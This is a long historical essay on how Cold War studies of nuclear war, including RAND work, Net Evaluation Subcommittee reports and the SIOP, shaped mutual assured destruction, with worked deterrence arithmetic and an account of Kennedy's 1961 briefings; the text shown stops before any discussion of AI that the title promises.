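# Mutually assured destruction: how studies of nuclear war shaped deterrence, and whether AI could be deterred in the same way

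## Why nuclear war had to be studied rather than learned from experience

Mutual assured destruction (MAD) is the condition in which each of two nuclear powers can destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack. The phrase also names the policy of accepting or deliberately preserving this condition. Both senses date from the Cold War, the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union that ran from the late 1940s to 1991. The two countries built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons and backed opposite sides in wars around the world, but never openly fought each other.

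One explanation attributes much of that restraint to analysts who worked out in advance what a nuclear war would do. On this account, their findings persuaded leaders that neither side could win, that conviction led to MAD, and MAD then discouraged the great powers from fighting each other directly. *General, I Have Fought Just as Many Nuclear Wars as You Have* (Kaufman, Paine and colleagues, 2012), published in the *American Historical Review*, makes a version of this case. It examines "prevision", which includes intelligence estimates, future scenarios, simulations and technology forecasts. The Columbia historian Matthew Connelly and nine of his students wrote the paper. According to the summary in The Wilson Quarterly's *The rewards of being wrong about nuclear war* (2013), they argue that anticipating the future did perhaps more than learning from the past to keep the Cold War cold. They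 also concede a serious drawback: the United States built a huge arsenal on hair-trigger alert against a surprise attack that, on the evidence of the Soviet archives, Moscow never planned.

### Experts without experience

Military planners ordinarily rely on evidence from past wars. An officer in 1950 could learn from two world wars how fast an armoured division moves or how much bombing a factory can take, but he had almost no such evidence about nuclear war. Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed what one bomb does to a city, but Japan had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and no two countries have yet fired nuclear weapons at each other. The American Conservative recounts that Bernard Brodie, then a young military analyst, exclaimed at the news of Hiroshima that everything he had written was obsolete.

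Military officers had no more experience of fighting a nuclear war than civilians did, which helped civilians gain a role in planning for one. Alain Enthoven held a doctorate in economics and had worked at RAND, a research institute with close ties to the US Air Force, before he joined the Pentagon under Robert McNamara, who became Secretary of Defense in 1961. Time, in *Defense*, gave Enthoven's age as 32 and reported that his methods infuriated generals. When an Air Force officer doubted his advice on nuclear war plans, Enthoven replied, "General, I have fought just as many nuclear wars as you have." *Politically unthinkable* (Michaels, 2024) attributes the reply to Enthoven, citing Fred Kaplan's history of the nuclear strategists, *The Wizards of Armageddon*. Herman Kahn, another RAND analyst, used to ask his military critics how many thermonuclear wars they had fought recently.

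The retort makes the economist the general's equal on nuclear war, but not his superior, and Enthoven seems to have known this. In a 1986 interview for *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, held by the American Archive of Public Broadcasting, he said that nobody had ever found a rational way to fight a nuclear war, so planning for one was hypothetical and abstract.

Michaels objects to the premise that there was no experience to learn from. Nuclear states have gone through dozens of wars and crises since 1945, and these are relevant to how a government in a crisis would come to use a nuclear weapon. Scenario writers mostly skipped that question. They assumed the decision to fire and studied what came next, which is why nuclear weapons are used so often in their scenarios, though none has been used in a war since 1945. The objection is a good one, but crises only show how leaders behave short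 of nuclear use. They don't show how many people would die if restraint failed, or which weapons would still work the next morning, so experts had to rely on calculation for those questions.

### First strikes, second strikes and their targets

Enthoven's description of an American squadron base around 1960 helps illustrate the basic terms. About fifteen B-52 bombers stood wing tip to wing tip, and one or two Soviet intercontinental missiles could destroy all of them. Suppose a country has ten such bases, with 150 bombers in all, and one submarine at sea with sixteen missiles. A hostile power fires twenty missiles at the bases.

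That is a first strike, a nuclear attack meant to destroy the enemy's nuclear forces before the enemy can use them. It is also a counterforce attack, because it targets military forces, especially nuclear weapons. Strategists call an attack on cities and industry countervalue. The first strike destroys the bombers, but the attacker cannot find the submarine. The defender therefore still has a second-strike capability, which is the ability to absorb a first strike and inflict unacceptable damage in return. Unacceptable damage means a level of loss judged sufficient to deter a government from attacking.

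The submarine's captain might now fire at the attacker's cities, or he might fire at missile silos that the attacker has not yet emptied, so that fewer weapons land on his own country. Reducing one's own losses is called damage limitation, which also includes intercepting incoming weapons and sheltering the population. Because a counterforce strike can either start a war or try to limit the damage from one, an enemy who sees a government buy accurate missiles cannot easily tell which use it intends.

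### When a threat deters

Deterrence means preventing an act by making its expected cost exceed its expected gain in the eyes of the one who might commit it. The last part matters. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute (1964) made the enemy's own understanding, and his resulting decision that the risks outweigh the gains, part of the definition. As a formula, a threat of retaliation deters an attack when

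p × L > G

where G is what the attacker expects to gain, L is the loss that retaliation would cause him, and p is the probability that retaliation comes. All three are the attacker's estimates, and the defender can only try to influence them.

Suppose the attacker in the example values his gain at 20 units and each missile that lands on one of his cities as a loss of 50. If the defender has only the 150 bombers, the first strike destroys them all, so L is zero and the attacker comes out ahead whatever the defender has threatened. With the submarine at sea, its 16 missiles raise L to 16 × 50, or 800. The attacker then expects to lose more than he gains if he puts the chance of retaliation above 20/800, or 2.5 per cent.

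Real bombers were not quite so vulnerable, since Enthoven estimated that with warning perhaps a third of them could take off in time. He thought this a poor option because the other two-thirds and the base would still be lost, and because launching hundreds of bombers in a crisis might look to Moscow like the start of an attack. Missiles in a submarine could wait for months. President Kennedy's 1961 budget message, which the U.S. Naval Institute article quotes, also required the surviving forces to penetrate the enemy's defences. If the attacker in the example could shoot down half of the submarine's missiles, L would fall to 400 and the necessary chance of retaliation would double to 5 per cent.

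Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at RAND, had made the general argument in the late 1950s. RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* warns against confusing deterrence with matching the enemy weapon for weapon, because one outmoded bomb from an obsolete bomber might destroy many modern jets and missiles on the ground. Deterrence, Wohlstetter wrote, requires "a capability to strike second." This requirement left open how large the force should be. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a commentary on Wohlstetter, accepted that only the weapons left after an attack count, and concluded that American strength must be overwhelming so that enough would be left. Enthoven and his colleagues started from the same premise and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They stopped bomber production and sped up work on the Minuteman missile, which sat in a concrete and steel silo,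 and the submarine-launched Polaris.

Vulnerable forces also tempt even a government that wants no war to preempt, which means to strike first in the belief that the enemy is about to strike. If both sides keep their bombers in the open, each can disarm the other by shooting first, and each knows that the other knows it. In a passage that the Hudson Institute reproduces, Kahn wrote that a minor crisis or an accident could then touch off a "reciprocal fear of surprise attack". A hidden submarine on each side removes most of the temptation to strike first.

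### MAD as a fact and MAD as a policy

MAD exists once each side has second-strike forces large enough to ruin the other, whether or not anyone approves of it. A teaching page, *The Strategic Nuclear Balance During the Cold War*, dates MAD from 1968 and classes 1962 to 1967 as a period of American superiority.

MAD as a policy means choosing to accept that fact. A government that follows it leaves its own cities open to retaliation and refrains from threatening the other side's submarines and silos, on the theory that two safe deterrents are better than one. A government can also reject the policy while still living under the fact, and spend heavily on damage limitation in the hope of escaping it. Joseph Nye, a Harvard political scientist who had run nonproliferation policy in the Carter administration, writes in *Nuclear Ethics Revisited* that one can condemn MAD as a policy and still be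 unable to escape it "as an existential condition."

How much credit the experts deserve depends on this distinction. If the fact of mutual vulnerability kept the peace, the credit belongs mostly to engineers and weapons budgets, and the analysts contributed mainly by steering money towards forces that could survive an attack. If peace depended on leaders choosing to live with vulnerability, or understanding that it was real, the studies' findings could have mattered a great deal.

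### Why anyone would believe a suicidal threat

The weak point in the inequality is p. After a first strike, retaliating against the attacker's cities would save nobody at home and would probably provoke a second attack. A rational government would therefore have little reason to carry out its threat, and an attacker who expects this may estimate that p is close to zero.

The difficulty may be smaller than it looks when the homeland is attacked, since vengeance is a strong motive, as Arms Control Wonk (2017) points out. Protecting an ally is harder. Western planners in the 1950s presumed that a full Soviet invasion would defeat NATO's forces in central Europe, so the United States threatened a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. As Soviet missiles multiplied, carrying out that threat came to mean sacrificing American cities to defend West Berlin. Enthoven recalled in his American Archive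 of Public Broadcasting interview that Kennedy called this a choice between suicide and surrender. Kennedy's administration responded partly by building up conventional forces in Europe, so that it would not have to use nuclear weapons first.

The economist Thomas Schelling proposed a different solution. *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, has a chapter on what Schelling (1980) calls "the threat that leaves something to chance." If a man in a rowing boat threatens to capsize it and drown both himself and his passenger unless the passenger rows, nobody will believe him. But if he starts rocking the boat, the passenger has reason to worry, because it may now tip over without anyone deciding to capsize it. Crises and small wars between nuclear powers work similarly. False alarms, panicky officers and misread intentions become more likely as forces go on alert, so a government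 can expose its opponent to a real danger of general war without choosing general war. The threat is believable because the government shares that danger.

Schelling also worked out how large the danger has to be. Suppose the opponent gains 1 if he defies the threat and escapes disaster, and loses X if disaster comes. If the probability of disaster is π, defiance is worth (1 − π) − πX to him, which is negative when π is greater than 1/(1 + X). If disaster is nineteen times as bad as the prize is good, a risk of just over one in twenty will stop him. This is the earlier inequality with the forfeited prize counted as part of the loss. The threatener should keep the risk as near to that minimum as possible, because he is exposed to it too if he has misjudged his opponent. Schelling pictured the brink of war as a curved slope that grows steeper towards the chasm, on which neither the climber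 nor the onlookers can say exactly how likely a slip is.

His argument solves the credibility problem but leads to what Nye calls the usability paradox. Weapons that could never go off deter nobody, but every step that makes their use more plausible also makes an unwanted war more likely. How much risk is enough to deter is a matter of judgment, though Nye thinks history shows that the probability of use does not have to be very high.

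### The crystal ball

Nye himself explains restraint more by what leaders can foresee. In 1985, he wrote with Graham Allison and Albert Carnesale in The New York Times' *Of Hawks, Doves* that a nuclear weapon resembles a crystal ball, since "any sane leader can foresee the outcome of nuclear war." He contrasts this with the rulers of 1914, most of whom expected a short war and a quick return to normal business. If they could have seen in August 1914 that by 1918 tens of millions would be dead, four empires destroyed and their own thrones gone, the First World War might not have happened. The crystal-ball effect is the restraint that comes from foreseeing how a war would end.

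Nye's crystal ball effect is compatible with Schelling's theory. A leader who believes, with Schelling, that no one can foresee how a crisis might lead to general war, and, with Nye, that such a war would clearly end in devastation, has good reason to avoid steps that could lead to it. But the effect works only on deliberate choices. Allison, Carnesale and Nye worried mainly about events getting out of control through accidents, stress or garbled orders, and they warned that inadvertence could shatter the crystal ball.

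Photographs of Hiroshima and films of hydrogen bomb tests may have been enough to frighten leaders without any help from analysts. Expert studies contributed to the crystal-ball effect only if they showed leaders something these images did not, such as how many of their own citizens would die even if their own first strike succeeded. American presidents did receive secret studies with such figures.

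### The three links in the claim

The claim that studies of nuclear war led to MAD, and so to peace among the great powers, depends on three causal links. Any one of them could be false even if the others are true, and each requires different evidence.

One way studies of nuclear war could have shaped deterrence is by changing what leaders believed. Showing this requires evidence that leaders read or heard the findings and thought differently afterwards, which diaries, minutes and later conduct can sometimes provide. If a leader was already as frightened as any study could have made him, that is evidence against this explanation.

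Studies can also shape doctrine, the official account of what the forces are for and how many are enough. The influence can easily run the other way, because a service that wants more weapons can commission a study that calls for them. In one such case mentioned in the Wilson Quarterly, the US Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, won control of the national war plan in 1960, and its computer simulations then showed new weaknesses in the Navy's carriers and missile submarines.

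The last, from beliefs or doctrine to peace, is the hardest to test because the great powers might have avoided war for other reasons. The absence of war also does not show that the danger was small. Schelling observed that a person who survives one round of Russian roulette has learned very little about whether the game is safe.

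## The first American studies and the war plan they produced, 1945 to 1960

### Deterrence before the studies

The idea that atomic weapons would deter war is older than any large official study of the effects of nuclear war. Jacob Viner, an economist at the University of Chicago, presented it at a conference there in September 1945. He argued that a surprise atomic attack would gain the attacker little, because the victim would still have bombs to retaliate with, and that fear of retaliation would tend to keep the peace.

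Brodie, then at Yale, developed the argument in *The Absolute Weapon* (1946), a collection of essays he edited. The American military had so far existed chiefly to win wars, he wrote, but "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them." He doubted that numerical superiority would count for much. If 2,000 bombs were enough to destroy either country's economy, a side with 6,000 would be little better off than one with 2,000. But his argument required that the United States still be able to retaliate after an attack, which meant protecting the retaliatory force and keeping it independent of the cities.

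This is already most of the logic of assured destruction, and neither man needed a secret study to reach it. Later analysts could add numbers and check whether Brodie's condition held.

### What an atomic air offensive would achieve

The first big official studies addressed a more traditional question, whether atomic bombing would win a war. In the autumn of 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, Secretary of Defense James Forrestal wanted to know what the planned air offensive would do to the Soviet Union. A committee of officers from all three services, under the Air Force general Hubert Harmon, reported in May 1949. They made the generous assumption that every bomb would reach its target in an attack on 70 Soviet cities. They expected the attack to kill about 2.7 million people, injure another 4 million and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent.

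Harmon's committee did not think the bombing would make the Soviet Union surrender. It might even rally the population behind its leaders, and the Red Army could still advance quickly into western Europe and the Middle East. But the officers wanted to use the bomb early in a war, since nothing else could do so much damage so fast. Their finding that the planned offensive would not be decisive could also be used to argue for a bigger one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff asked that spring for a large increase in bomb production, and President Truman approved one in October.

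Harmon's committee had assumed that the bombers would reach their targets. The Weapons Systems Evaluation Group, a new Pentagon body of officers and civilian scientists, examined that assumption in its first study, which its director presented to Truman in January 1950. The group thought that most of the bombers probably would get through. It was less confident that the offensive could be carried out on the planned scale, because supplies and overseas bases were short and intelligence about Soviet defences was poor.

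The National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014) points out that neither group estimated what a Soviet attack would do to the United States. Neither group worked at the presidential level. Leaving out such an estimate made sense in May 1949, because the Soviet Union did not test an atomic bomb until that August. But assessing mutual deterrence required estimates of the damage to both sides, and a study of one side's offensive could not provide them.

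### How to make a net evaluation

A net evaluation simulates a war between two sides and compares their losses. The National Security Council, the president's committee for defence and foreign policy, asked for a first version in August 1951. According to the CIA's *Paper Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency*, it arrived more than a year later, "after considerable delay and difficulty". The CIA director attached a note listing its shortcomings and asking for better machinery for producing such evaluations. Intelligence officers knew about Soviet forces and the military knew about American ones, and neither liked to share their information. A temporary subcommittee tried again in 1953. The Joint Chiefs' representative took part throughout but then, according to National Security Council papers, declined to endorse or reject the findings.

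President Eisenhower made the arrangement permanent in 1955 with the Net Evaluation Subcommittee (NESC). The chairman of the Joint Chiefs presided, and the other members were the heads of the CIA, the Atomic Energy Commission, civil defence and two internal security committees, but the State Department had no seat. *A Net Evaluation Subcommittee* (Lay, 1958), circulated by the council's executive secretary, contained the directive that governed the work from the summer of 1958. The directive required a report every November on a hypothetical war about three years ahead, covering both open and clandestine attacks.

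The staff first assumed how the war would start, and the president had to approve that assumption. They wrote a Soviet war plan from intelligence estimates and an American one from the forces due to be in service, then played the two against each other, using fixed factors for outcomes such as how many bombers the defences would shoot down. This produced a list for each country of where weapons had exploded. From these lists they calculated blast damage and the spread of fallout, which is radioactive debris that drifts downwind and settles. They then used those results to estimate deaths, lost industry and surviving forces, and compared the two sides.

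Lay's directive called for a full account of the injury to the United States but only a general estimate of the destruction in the Soviet Union, which Eisenhower did not expect to be analysed in detail. Any judgement about which country would fare better therefore compared a careful estimate with a rough one.

### The reports of 1954 to 1959

The results below, from the National Security Archive, include a 1954 report by the NESC's immediate forerunner.

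| Report | War the staff imagined | American dead | Effect on the Soviet side | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 | Attack in mid-1957 by about 1,000 bombers | 3.1 to 9.6 million in industrial areas, depending on the bombers' altitude and whether people left the cities | Not the subject of the study | Disruption of American political, social and economic life |
| 1957 | Four versions of an attack in 1960 | 85 million, or 46 million with air defences ready | No remaining ability to deliver a nuclear attack on the United States | Both countries devastated |
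| 1958 | Surprise attack in May 1961 | 50 million after a year | 196 million dead in the Sino-Soviet bloc after 30 days | Balance of strength with the United States |
| 1959 | Attack in 1962, with US forces on high alert for 48 hours | 60 million within a year | 96 million Soviet dead | Soviet Union worse hit, but both sides able to fight on in a limited way |

These figures don't form a trend, because the staff changed the war scenario and their estimate of the enemy from year to year. The National Security Council's *Megatonage Involved in Previous Net Evaluation Studies* gives the explosive power that the Soviet Union landed on the United States in each hypothetical surprise attack. It was 600 megatons in the 1955 study, 4,407 in 1956, 3,905 in 1957 and 2,186 in 1958. (A megaton equals a million tons of TNT.) The jump in 1956 came largely from a new intelligence estimate that roughly quadrupled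 the assumed Soviet stockpile, as staff officers explained in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum for Admiral Radford* (1956).

Although their figures varied, every report from 1955 onwards found that a general nuclear war would devastate both countries. The officers who summarised the 1956 report for Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wrote that by 1959 either side would be able to launch an attack resulting in "mutual destruction". No administration adopted assured destruction as a standard until years later. But the officers also wrote that after a war in 1956 the Soviet Union would have 26 weapons left, while the allies would have 80 per cent of their stockpile and could end any further resistance. Readers could therefore conclude either that both sides would be ruined or that the United States would win.

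### The war of May 1961

The National Security Council's *1958 Report of the Net Evaluation Subcommittee* shows how the staff drew conclusions from an imagined Soviet attack. At midnight in Washington, as 14 May 1961 ends, an eight-megaton bomb explodes in Soviet diplomatic premises there and another in the offices of the Soviet delegation to the United Nations in New York. At the same moment, the first of 140 intercontinental missiles cross the American warning line, 354 bombers approach across the Arctic, and eleven submarines attack the continental United States. Eight more bombers, disguised as British airliners, have already entered along the air routes.

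Within half an hour, the Soviet attack has destroyed about half the bases of Strategic Air Command (SAC) and 1,255 of its aircraft. Most of the planes on alert survive because SAC orders them off one minute after the attack begins, and the first leave the runway five minutes later. The Soviet planners have not alerted their shorter-range forces in advance, for fear of revealing the attack, so allied units overseas also have time to launch.

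The attack runs for 30 hours. Soviet forces get 909 nuclear weapons past the inner radar line, and American defences destroy 274 of them. Of the rest, 553 explode in or near the United States, with a combined yield of 2,186 megatons. Of these, 398 hit military targets, only 87 hit non-military targets, and 68 miss. The misses still account for 618 megatons and add heavily to heat and fallout.

The attack kills 12 million of 179 million Americans outright. Radiation causes most of the later deaths, and after a year 50 million people are dead and 9 million are sick or injured. Blast damages about 4 per cent of the country's land, while lethal radiation at its greatest extent covers half of it. A fifth of industry is destroyed, and radiation closes another three-fifths for two weeks to a year. Almost nobody in the federal government is left except the vice-president and the Secretary of the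 Interior. Large parts of the population live by barter for up to a year. The staff still thought it highly probable that the United States would survive as a nation.

The United States retaliates against every part of the Sino-Soviet bloc, meaning the Soviet Union, its European satellites, China and North Korea. Some 805 SAC bombers penetrate Soviet defences, which shoot down 367 of SAC's aircraft. American forces deliver 5,810 megatons on the Soviet Union and 705 on China. Of the bloc's 952 million people, 71 million die immediately, 196 million are dead after 30 days and 215 million after six months. The Soviet Union loses 114 million of its 206 million people in those six months, and its national output falls by about three-quarters in the first year.

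From this the staff concluded that war would devastate vast areas of both countries, "but the balance of strength would be on the side of the United States". The staff was comparing the forces left, which were more than 400 usable bombers in SAC and 67 in the Soviet long-range force. It also expected American industry to recover eventually, while the Soviet Union would cease to be a world power. The Center for Public Integrity found similar optimism in most of the subcommittee's reports, which implied that the United States would essentially win.

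The 1958 conclusion was fragile. The staff played out the war only once, with one Soviet plan and one American plan, and they called any evaluation three years ahead "necessarily speculative". They gave the Soviet Union 500 missiles to fire at the United States, but by the autumn of 1961 American intelligence estimated that it had between 10 and 25 launchers. That assumption favored the Soviet Union, but the result also depended on the American alert bombers getting at least 15 minutes' warning. Without it, the staff wrote, the balance could lie with the Soviet Union.

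The death tolls also left out much of the damage that fire would do. The 1958 staff did include fires that burned 169,000 square miles in their scenario, but the National Security Archive describes this as one of few explicit references to mass fires in the NESC summaries. Large fires are a predictable result of a nuclear explosion and can destroy more than the blast does. In *Whole World on Fire* (2004), the sociologist Lynn Eden traced the omission to the Second World War, when American air planners learned to calculate blast damage to factories and came to regard fire as too unpredictable to count. Leaving out fire made nuclear war look less deadly and each bomb look weaker, which gave planners a reason to assign more bombs to a target.

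### Bombers that might not survive

Researchers at RAND were already familiar with the 15-minute condition. In 1951 the Air Force had asked RAND how to choose overseas bases for its bombers. RAND gave the question to Wohlstetter, who finished a long secret study, *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*, with Fred Hoffman, Robert Lutz and Henry Rowen in 1954.

A base near the Soviet Union shortens the bombers' flight to their targets, which saves tankers and fuel, but it also lengthens the supply line from the United States and shortens the flight of Soviet bombers sent to destroy the base. Most planners had considered the distance to the targets and neglected how close the base was to Soviet bombers. The RAND team compared whole systems of bases by estimating how much it would cost, with each system, to destroy a fixed set of Soviet targets after a Soviet first strike. The system the Air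 Force was then building did badly. The team estimated that about 120 bombs of modest size could destroy three-quarters or more of the medium bombers at their overseas bases. It recommended keeping the bombers in the United States and using foreign bases only for brief refuelling stops, and the Air Force adopted much of this plan.

Wohlstetter's "The Delicate Balance of Terror", written in 1958 and published in *Foreign Affairs* the following January, made the general point in public. Wohlstetter argued that deterrence depended on a retaliatory force that could keep running in peacetime at a bearable cost. After an attack, the force had to survive, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the defences and destroy targets that the enemy might have sheltered or dispersed. He was disputing a common Western belief that deterrence would be automatic once both sides had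 hydrogen bombs, because neither could then attack.

A weapon must pass all five wartime obstacles to destroy its target, so its chance of success is the product of its chances at each one. In an invented example, if four in five weapons pass each obstacle, about 33 per cent (0.8 to the fifth power) of a force of 500 destroy their targets, or 164 weapons. If a surprise attack leaves only one weapon in five intact and nothing else changes, the share falls to 8 per cent, or 41 weapons. The example illustrates Wohlstetter's warning against matching the enemy weapon for weapon.

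Wohlstetter was right that retaliation was not automatic, a problem Brodie had also seen in 1946. He had less support for his assumption that Soviet leaders were likely to exploit it, because his method measured an enemy's capabilities but not its intentions. The warning did not come only from RAND, since each NESC report from 1956 onwards had also called a protected retaliatory force indispensable. When the United States later spent heavily on missiles in silos and submarines, it was acting on advice from several sources, so it is hard to say how much of the change any one study caused.

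### A president asks for fewer targets

Eisenhower took the briefings seriously. After an early one, in January 1956, he wrote in his diary that the United States would suffer almost total economic collapse and lose its federal government, and that about two-thirds of its population would need medical care, most of which would not be available. He noted that the Soviet Union would suffer about three times as much damage, but this seems to have given him little comfort. He considered whether the United States could reduce its losses by striking first, and dismissed the idea as contrary to American traditions and practically impossible. The entry is good evidence that a study could impress the consequences of war on a president, but weaker evidence that it changed his policy, since he had shown no wish for such a war beforehand.

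Eisenhower also shaped the studies. After the 1957 briefing he met members of the council and the subcommittee to discuss what kinds of attack future reports should assume, according to National Security Council minutes. In the 1957 scenario SAC had aimed at military targets, including 74 government control centres, and the staff had classed the damage from fallout and stray weapons as a "bonus". For 1958 Eisenhower called for a scenario that aimed instead to paralyse the Russian nation immediately, and the staff targeted every Soviet city of more than 25,000 people.

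Eisenhower thought the result was excessive when he saw it on 20 November 1958. In the National Security Council (1958) minutes, he recalls that the military once had a much shorter list of Soviet targets and believed that destroying those would be enough. He wanted to return to the targets whose loss would paralyse the country "most economically". Neil McElroy, the Secretary of Defense, objected that even if the United States destroyed every Soviet city, dispersed and hardened missile sites could go on firing. Eisenhower replied that there was a human limit to the devastation people could endure, and that the devastation in the briefing would already have destroyed the Soviet will to fight. He said nobody could then insist on "a 100 per cent pulverization of the Soviet Union".

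Gerard Smith, who directed policy planning at the State Department, heard the same briefing and was more troubled by it. He told his superiors in *Oral Presentation of the Annual Report of the Net Evaluation Subcommittee* that the plan called for 100 megatons of weapons against Moscow, and that the staff assumed 66 megatons would arrive. He reckoned that 100 megatons equalled 5,000 Hiroshima bombs. He also doubted the morality of a retaliation whose fallout would kill people in countries that had no part in the war.

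At the meeting Gordon Gray, the president's national security adviser, proposed a study of whether retaliation against mainly military targets or against an "optimum mix" of military and urban-industrial targets would deter better. Gray also wanted the study to consider counterforce, which meant striking enemy forces before they could be used, in case the United States received unmistakable warning that a Soviet attack was coming. Eisenhower, who had complained that there were too many targets, agreed.

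The Air Force immediately argued for the last of these. On 2 December Colonel Brian Gunderson, a staff officer, briefed the subcommittee on how the service would fight a general war in 1962. He said American policy ruled out preventive war but did not require the country to suffer a devastating attack before launching its own bombers. He argued that a force able to destroy the whole Soviet nuclear delivery system would also be the best deterrent.

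### The optimum mix and the single plan

General Thomas Hickey, the NESC's new staff director, delivered the study on 30 October 1959. It ran to several hundred pages and was so secret that even the subcommittee's regular members, including the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, did not take part. Hickey's staff added a third option, attacking cities and industry alone, and found the mix of military and urban-industrial targets better than either alternative. The National Security Archive reports that a successful attack on the mix would destroy or neutralise most of the enemy's nuclear delivery forces and slow its armies. It would also wreck government controls, paralyse war industries indefinitely and cause casualties above 35 per cent in the Soviet Union and 15 per cent in China.

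Hickey's staff believed that this would leave the United States in a position to "prevail", which official policy defined as surviving as a nation while its enemies lost the will and ability to wage war. But they wrote that once the Soviet Union had a force of long-range missiles, this assumption would become questionable and American survival itself might be doubtful. They proposed developing the means to destroy the missiles at their source and getting as much warning as possible. Seeing American vulnerability more clearly had led them towards counterforce, the opposite of what a believer in MAD would have concluded.

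The study's most consequential number was its damage standard, a 90 per cent probability of achieving the required damage at each target. The staff called for this standard because destroying every target with certainty was impractical and too expensive. They put the chance of delivering a weapon to its release point at between 75 and 90 per cent.

A simple calculation shows what such a standard does to a war plan. If each weapon has probability *p* of reaching and sufficiently damaging its target, and the weapons succeed or fail independently, then *n* weapons succeed with probability

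1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose a weapon has a 75 per cent chance of arriving and, if it arrives, an 80 per cent chance of doing the required damage. Then *p* is 0.6, or 60 per cent. Two weapons raise the chance of doing that damage to 84 per cent and three raise it to about 94, so the planner must assign three. The third weapon adds less than 10 percentage points, and in most cases the first two would already have wrecked the target. If the planner also leaves fire out of the damage estimate, *p* falls and the number of weapons rises again. For a thousand targets, the rule would require three thousand weapons, even though nobody had decided that this total was sensible.

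The Joint Chiefs disagreed about Hickey's report but approved the optimum mix. In 1960 a new planning staff, working under SAC's direction in Omaha, turned it into the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP), the first unified American plan for general nuclear war. Some form of coordination was probably coming even without the study, because the Navy was about to send its first Polaris missile submarines to sea and the services would have hit many of the same targets separately without a common plan. Hickey's staff contributed the mixture of targets and the habit of asking for 90 per cent or more.

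The first version, SIOP-62, was very large. *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961), a memorandum for the new president's military adviser, put the alert force at nearly 900 bombers and missiles with almost 1,500 weapons, ready on an hour's warning. Given 28 hours, the full force would have about 2,300 bombers and missiles with about 3,400 weapons. George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser, and some Navy and Army leaders considered the plan's damage requirements overkill and wanted them reduced, but they stayed high for years.

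Kistiakowsky went to Omaha in November 1960 to examine the plan and reported back to the president. "The Origins of Overkill" (1983), by the historian David Rosenberg, says Eisenhower told his naval aide that the report frightened the devil out of him. Eisenhower still approved the plan, in one of the last acts of his administration.

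## What Kennedy was told, and how he acted, 1961 to 1963

John F. Kennedy inherited the SIOP and the subcommittee whose work had informed it. His presidency is the best available test of whether a study could change a leader's mind, because he heard three net evaluations and faced two nuclear crises between the first and the last.

### The briefing of 20 July 1961

The first briefing came during a crisis over Berlin. In June the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had given the West until December to negotiate a German peace treaty that would make West Berlin a neutral "free city". Dean Acheson, a former Secretary of State, advised Kennedy that only American readiness for nuclear war would deter Khrushchev. Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on the White House staff, objected to Kennedy that Acheson had not defined the nuclear option, and said the President was entitled to know concretely what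 nuclear war was likely to mean before anyone asked him to choose it.

On 20 July the NESC briefed Kennedy on its study of a nuclear war with the Soviet Union. The report was due every year, so the briefing may have had nothing to do with Schlesinger's advice. The staff had imagined a Soviet surprise attack in the autumn of 1963, beginning with missiles fired from submarines at SAC's bases. According to the National Security Archive, the attack would have killed between 48 and 71 million Americans outright. Fallout at its worst would have covered between 45 and 71 per cent of American homes. After a month, 67 million people would have been dead in the Soviet Union and 76 million in China. The staff wrote that the destruction would "practically defy accurate assessment".

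Dean Rusk, the Secretary of State, called the briefing "an awesome experience". He and McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, both recorded that Kennedy turned to Rusk after a briefing on nuclear war and said, "And we call ourselves the human race." This was probably the same briefing, because Bundy placed the remark after a net assessment in the summer of 1961. But Rusk's memoirs date the meeting to shortly after the administration took office, and the journalist Richard Reeves dated the remark to September. Kennedy heard another briefing that month on the war plan itself, and the text of that briefing survives as the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan* (1961).

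Other memories of the July meeting are less reliable. Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defence, recalled that an Air Force general presented the evaluation as though to a kindergarten class, that Kennedy walked out in the middle, and that "we never had another one." But Hickey, who directed the staff, was an Army general, and Kennedy's name is on the attendance list for the next year's briefing.

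### A plan to attack, or a study of being attacked

The economist James Galbraith gave the meeting a more sinister reading in The American Prospect in 1994. He relied on notes that Colonel Howard Burris had written for Vice-President Lyndon Johnson. Burris recorded that the study assumed "a surprise attack in late 1963, preceded by a period of heightened tensions", but did not say which side would attack. Kennedy asked whether anyone had ever assessed the damage that a preemptive attack would do to the Soviet Union. He also asked about an attack in the winter of 1962, and Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, replied that it would be much less effective because it would involve considerably fewer missiles. Kennedy then told everyone present not to disclose even the subject of the meeting.

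Galbraith concluded that military and intelligence leaders had shown Kennedy a plan to launch a first strike on the Soviet Union at the end of 1963, when the American lead in missiles might be large enough for it to succeed. If Galbraith was right, Kennedy was asking about fallout drifting back from the Soviet Union when he asked how long citizens would have to stay in shelters.

The National Security Archive argues that Galbraith confused an analytical exercise with the war planning done elsewhere in the government. In the scenario described in the declassified summary, the Soviet Union launches a surprise attack and the United States retaliates. Burris's notes are compatible with this. Kennedy would have had little reason to ask whether anyone had assessed a preemptive attack if he had just heard such an assessment, and Dulles, whose agency estimated Soviet forces, could have been talking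 about Soviet missiles. The evidence better supports Galbraith's view that American officials took the idea of striking first seriously. The SIOP allowed for preemption, and the NESC's next two annual reports each included wars that the United States began.

### What the briefing may have changed

Rusk gave the clearest testimony that the briefing mattered. In his 1990 memoirs, he wrote that it convinced any of them who had doubts that a nuclear war must never be fought. As a result, he wrote, they worked for a stable deterrent. Theodore Sorensen, one of Kennedy's closest aides, wrote in 1965 that the briefing had confirmed harsh facts the president already knew, including that neither side could win a nuclear war in any rational sense.

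Sorensen wrote much closer to the event, but his account may also be neater than what happened. He listed it as a known fact that a first strike by either side would bring devastating retaliation. Galbraith points out that this was not yet clearly true in 1961, when the Soviet Union had almost no working intercontinental missiles.

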